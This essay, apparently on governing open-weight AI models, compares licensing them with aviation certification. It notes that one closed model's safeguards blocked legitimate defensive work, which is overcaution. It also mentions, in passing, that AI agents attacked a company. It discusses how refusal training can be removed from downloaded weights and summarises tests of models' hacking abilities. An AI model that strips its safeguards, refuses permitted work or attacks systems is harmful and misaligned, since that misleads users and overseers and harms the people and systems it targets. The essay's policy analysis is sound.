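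## Open-weight models: approval without an identifiable operator

Several developers give away the weights of very large models, so a criminal can run a capable model on a private server without stealing one. Most people who download the weights have lawful plans. A regulator could test such a model before release as thoroughly as any other, but afterward it may not know who is running the model, and it can't recall the copies. Aviation regulators also allow some aircraft whose designs they haven't approved, such as home-built airplanes and ultralights, but they limit the harm these aircraft can do.

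### The release of Mistral Large 4

On October 6, 2026, the French company Mistral AI offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its own service and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them on Hugging Face on October 29, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about one trillion parameters but uses about 52 billion of them at each step. Mistral's examples show it running on eight chips, so the bank could run it on one server in its basement.

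Mistral's license lets anyone fine-tune the model and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate commercial license from Mistral to offer the model to others as a service.

For 23 days, a regulator could have tested Mistral's model, ordered changes or had it withdrawn, just as it could with a closed model. Mistral reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but also conceded that the model could make real attacks easier. An examiner would want to repeat the test, since the figure is Mistral's own. Even if confirmed, the figure would apply only to the model as released, because people who have the weights can remove its safeguards.

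After October 29, the certificates would work quite differently for different users.

| Certificate | If the bank downloads the model | If a criminal downloads it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Mistral holds it, and the bank runs the approved version | Mistral holds it, but the criminal may have changed the model |
| Production | The bank, for the way it loads and runs copies | Nobody |
| Airworthiness | The bank, which can show that its copy matches Mistral's | Nobody |
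| Operator | The bank | Nobody |
| Pilot | The bank's employee, if the job needs a license | Nobody |

The bank therefore remains subject to regulation even though the weights are public. It still has an address, a banking license and examiners who visit. If Mistral published a corrected version of the model, a regulator could order the bank to install it.

The criminal would ignore the same order. The regulator could also tell Hugging Face to remove the original file, but people who already had it could keep it and pass it on. Even law-abiding people who modify the model will rarely cross the EU's one-third threshold, above which they would take on a developer's duties.

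### Home-built aircraft and ultralights

The FAA issues an experimental certificate for an amateur-built aircraft if people built the "major portion" of it solely for their own education or recreation. Pilots call this the 51 percent rule. A builder may start from a kit, but the kit's manufacturer must leave more than half of the construction tasks undone. Otherwise a factory could sell finished airplanes as hobby projects and avoid type certification.

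An amateur-built aircraft needs no type certificate, and the rule for it sets no maximum weight or speed. Most of the limits are on its use. The owner has to register the aircraft, and the pilot needs a certificate. The FAA or its representative inspects the finished aircraft and typically confines its first 25 to 40 hours of flying to a test area. Like other experimental aircraft, it can't carry paying passengers, and the pilot must warn anyone on board that it is experimental.

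These aircraft are more dangerous than factory-built ones. A 2012 NTSB study found that they made up about a tenth of the US general aviation fleet, which excludes airliners, but had about a fifth of its fatal accidents in 2011. The FAA accepts this because most of the risk falls on people who chose to fly in them.

Ultralights have even fewer requirements. Under Part 103 of the aviation rules, neither the pilot nor the aircraft needs a certificate, and the owner doesn't have to register the aircraft. In return, a powered ultralight must have only one seat, weigh less than 254 pounds empty, hold no more than five gallons of fuel and have a top speed of no more than 55 knots (about 63 miles per hour). The pilot may fly only for recreation, mostly in daylight, and never over a congested part of a town or an outdoor crowd.

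The heaviest permitted ultralight weighs about 209 kilograms with full fuel and an 80-kilogram pilot. A 1,500-kilogram car moving at the same speed has about seven times as much kinetic energy. An ultralight can kill someone on the ground, but it would do far less damage than a crashing airliner.

The amateur-built rule is a poor match for someone who fine-tunes Mistral Large 4, because Mistral did nearly all the work and that person may have added only a few hours of training. The rule would suit a university group that trains its own small model for research. But even an amateur builder has to register the airplane, while someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can stay anonymous.

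### A capability limit for open models

Ultralights suggest a simpler rule, under which a developer could freely publish any model too weak to cause a catastrophe. *Certified Safe* and the proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI already exempt weaker models in various ways. A capability limit would let most open-weight developers, including those who make small models for translation or medical research, continue as they do now.

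A capability limit for open models would be harder to set than a maximum weight for ultralights. If an owner fits a larger engine to an ultralight, an inspector can weigh it to check whether it is still under the limit. A model can become more capable when someone fine-tunes it or gives it better tools, and that person may be in another country. Examiners should therefore judge an open model by the most dangerous version they can make from it.

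Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared the result with o3, one of its closed models. The modified model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. This was a sensible way to test an open model, although a company that wants to release a model should not be the only one testing it.

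An average score can also understate what a model is able to do. In July 2026, American and British government testers gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, but completed all 32 in one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). The simulated network was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders, so success against a real company would be less likely.

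Part 103 keeps ultralights away from crowds, but a regulator cannot restrict where a downloaded model is used. The capability limit would have to provide nearly all the protection, so it should be stricter than the limit for a hosted model.

The right limit also changes as defenses improve. A model that finds security flaws in old software becomes less dangerous once companies fix them, so a regulator could gradually raise the limit on cyberattack capability. A regulator has less room to do this in biology. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July, warned that a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

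### How far behind are open models?

If closed models stay ahead, defenders have some time to prepare before anyone can download the same abilities. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated this gap in *Open-weight models* using an index that combines many tests. As of May 29, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap varies by task, and it was about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

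The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

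| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, averaged since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Hacking skills of GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro's score against earlier closed models' scores | 93 days |

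The table doesn't show a clear trend, because the measures differ. AISI treated its network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared in its tests.

Reports from the autumn also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that it had narrowed again, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models might fall nine months behind because their developers were losing access to American chips and to the outputs of American models. It cited a broad index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and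 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. An open model can do the bank's work very well but be far behind at hacking.

Open models usually trail closed ones by four to seven months, which leaves little time to repair the world's software. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the usual gap had held, open models would have matched them between August and November. AISI warned against this prediction because a large jump may take longer to copy.

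Open models can also be cheaper to run. Using advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. DeepSeek's model was less capable on the main network, but someone with a small budget could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Safeguards that survive modification

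A regulator would have less need to know who operates a model if nobody could restore a dangerous ability after release. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the underlying knowledge in place. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models, and concluded that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

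In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep 6.9-billion-parameter models from learning about dangerous biology in the first place by filtering text about it out of the training data. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required and did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities.

They then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models resisted relearning it more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after the main training. However, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text, and a determined government could train them on much more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in a request, so filtering offers less protection if a model can search for the missing facts.

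Because filters miss some documents, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, tested directing what a model learned about biology into a particular group of weights and then deleting those weights. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common method of removing knowledge from a finished model. But the largest model tested had only 254 million parameters, about 1/4,000 as many as Mistral Large 4. Amodei has also mentioned "modular" training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched, as a promising way to make open models safer.

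These methods seem best suited to specialized knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous viruses. Hacking relies on skills that a model also needs for ordinary programming, so removing them might ruin the model for honest customers.

Regulators should also be careful about claims that a safeguard is permanent. In 2024, Qi and colleagues reexamined two published defenses and found that small changes to the tests could make the defenses fail. A type certificate for an open model could state how much retraining its safeguards had survived, much as an aircraft's data sheet states a maximum weight, but the regulator couldn't stop anyone from retraining the model beyond that amount.

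### Foreign designs

When an American airline wants to buy a foreign jet, the FAA can issue its own type certificate for the design without repeating every test. If the two countries have a suitable agreement, the foreign authority certifies that the design meets American requirements, and the FAA reviews the parts it considers most important before issuing the certificate. This process is called validation.

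Getting an approved aircraft accepted by another country's regulator can still take years. China approved its C919 airliner in 2022, and in 2025 the head of the European Union's aviation agency expected Europe's review to take another three to six years. Countries can also refuse entry to an aircraft that is already in service. In March 2019, after the second 737 MAX crash, China, the European Union and many others grounded the jet or closed their airspace to it before the FAA acted.

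The tests of Kimi K3 were a little like the technical part of validation. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI released their assessment on July 23. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

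The testers called their results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. The testing showed that governments can examine a foreign model before the developer releases its weights, at least when the developer offers the model online first, but neither agency could have stopped the release.

Barring American companies from using Kimi K3 would also protect Americans less than refusing to validate the C919 does. Without validation, the C919 can't carry passengers between Chicago and Denver, and a jet flying elsewhere can't harm people in the United States. But someone abroad could still download Kimi K3 and use it to attack an American bank over the internet.

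Amodei makes a similar argument against banning Chinese open models. He argues that a ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones using the models for crime. He wants safety testing to be global and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, which threaten it too. Aviation has international minimum standards, but no comparable agreement exists for AI models.

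Export controls on chips can affect foreign developers who never apply for a license. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had allegedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Such controls can slow a developer down, but they do so whether its models are safe or dangerous.

### The dispute of July 2026

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and the US government considered action against Chinese developers, including sanctions on developers accused of copying American research through distillation.

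Twenty-five companies and organizations published a letter on July 24 opposing restrictions on open weights. Microsoft signed it, despite its 2023 plan. LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight* reported that Google and OpenAI soon joined, and the number of signatories passed 270 by August 3. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

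The letter, which Microsoft published, argues that open models let universities and small companies build on advanced AI without paying for every use. Customers can keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. Outside researchers can find faults the developer missed, and defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models.

Much of this is true. Gao and colleagues could detect hosts that altered Meta's Llama models because Meta's published weights gave them a reference for comparison. The bank could keep customers' financial records on its own machines without risking the loss of its model in one evening, as happened to users of Fable 5.

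Hugging Face also had a good reason to want an open model that month. When OpenAI's agents attacked it, the company first tried to analyze the attack with Fable 5, but the model's safeguards didn't distinguish its defensive work from an attack. The company then used the open model GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. This is strong evidence that defenders need access to models without excessive safeguards, but weaker evidence for open weights, because the developer of a closed model could also arrange access for verified defenders in advance.

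The competition argument also has limits. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's view that open models shift power toward whoever has the most computing capacity and chips. Many of the signatories, including Nvidia and the large cloud companies, sell chips or computing capacity. Anthropic has an interest on the other side because it sells access to closed models, as do Google and OpenAI.

The letter accepts that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it also favors "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". These positions are hard to reconcile for open weights, because thousands of people may have the file by the time someone has demonstrated a serious harm. The letter's approach would work better for a closed model, which a developer can still withdraw.

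Anthropic wants mandatory pre-release tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei denies that this amounts to a ban and calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He thinks tests should determine whether an open model is riskier, rather than lawmakers' assumptions. He also disputes the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

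This is the better position on testing, but it doesn't settle who could stop a model that failed. Under Anthropic's June framework, a developer could publish its weights before the outside evaluator had finished, and a later fine would not undo the release. OpenAI's proposal would allow the same early release if the government missed its deadline. Both proposals need a stricter rule for open weights that makes the developer wait for a decision before publishing.

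Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers as whole companies, had meanwhile moved to OpenAI. A week before the letter, he said open models couldn't be governed once published. According to LeMagIT, he wrote that the government didn't need to ban Chinese models, because agencies could create enough legal uncertainty to make regulated companies avoid using those models. Under such pressure, the bank might well give up an open model without learning whether the model was safe, while a criminal would have no reason to stop using it.

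### The EU's exemptions

The EU's AI Act sets fewer requirements for some open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source license doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

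The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Their developers must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

Mistral hasn't disclosed which category Mistral Large 4 belongs to, according to news.at. The model has 52 billion active parameters. At six operations per active parameter for each token, its training would cross the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 32 trillion tokens (10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (6 × 52 × 10<sup>9</sup>)). Some developers have trained on more text than that, so the model's size isn't enough to determine its category.

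Mistral may not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licenses that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, and Mistral requires one from companies that want to host the model for others. Releasing a model's weights for download is therefore not enough to make it "open-source" under the Act.

The EU's distinction is sensible because it depends on risk as well as openness, but it has the usual weakness of a compute threshold. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before publishing a model, though the Commission can later order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous one. For open weights, such an order would stop the developer from distributing more copies but would not remove those already downloaded.

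### Licensing only closed models

A government that licensed powerful closed models and left open ones alone would control the most capable models and give defenders a few months to prepare. The license would also cover most people who use AI through a popular chatbot.

But the rule could shorten the preparation time it was meant to protect. If open models appear four months after comparable closed ones, and a government review delays each closed model by three months, the gap between public releases shrinks to one month. The gap would shrink less if open developers needed the closed model's outputs for distillation, because the review would delay them too. Some deployers would also switch to open models to avoid the cost of licensed ones.

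Microsoft's 2023 plan had the opposite problem, since it would have ruled out open releases of highly capable models even if tests found no serious danger.

A separate approval for publishing weights would avoid both problems. The developer would first get permission to host the model. It could apply to publish the weights once examiners had tested modified versions and defenders had had time to use the hosted one. A six-month delay is easier to correct than a premature approval, because a release can't be reversed. That argument could justify waiting forever, so the law should set a deadline and require the regulator to identify a specific danger if it refuses.

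Such a rule could bind Mistral in Europe or Meta in the United States, but Moonshot could still publish a similar model from China. If it did, refusing Mistral permission would deprive European researchers and banks of a European model, but criminals could still download Moonshot's. A refusal would do the most good if no comparable weights were already public, or if the other countries able to produce them had agreed to the same test.
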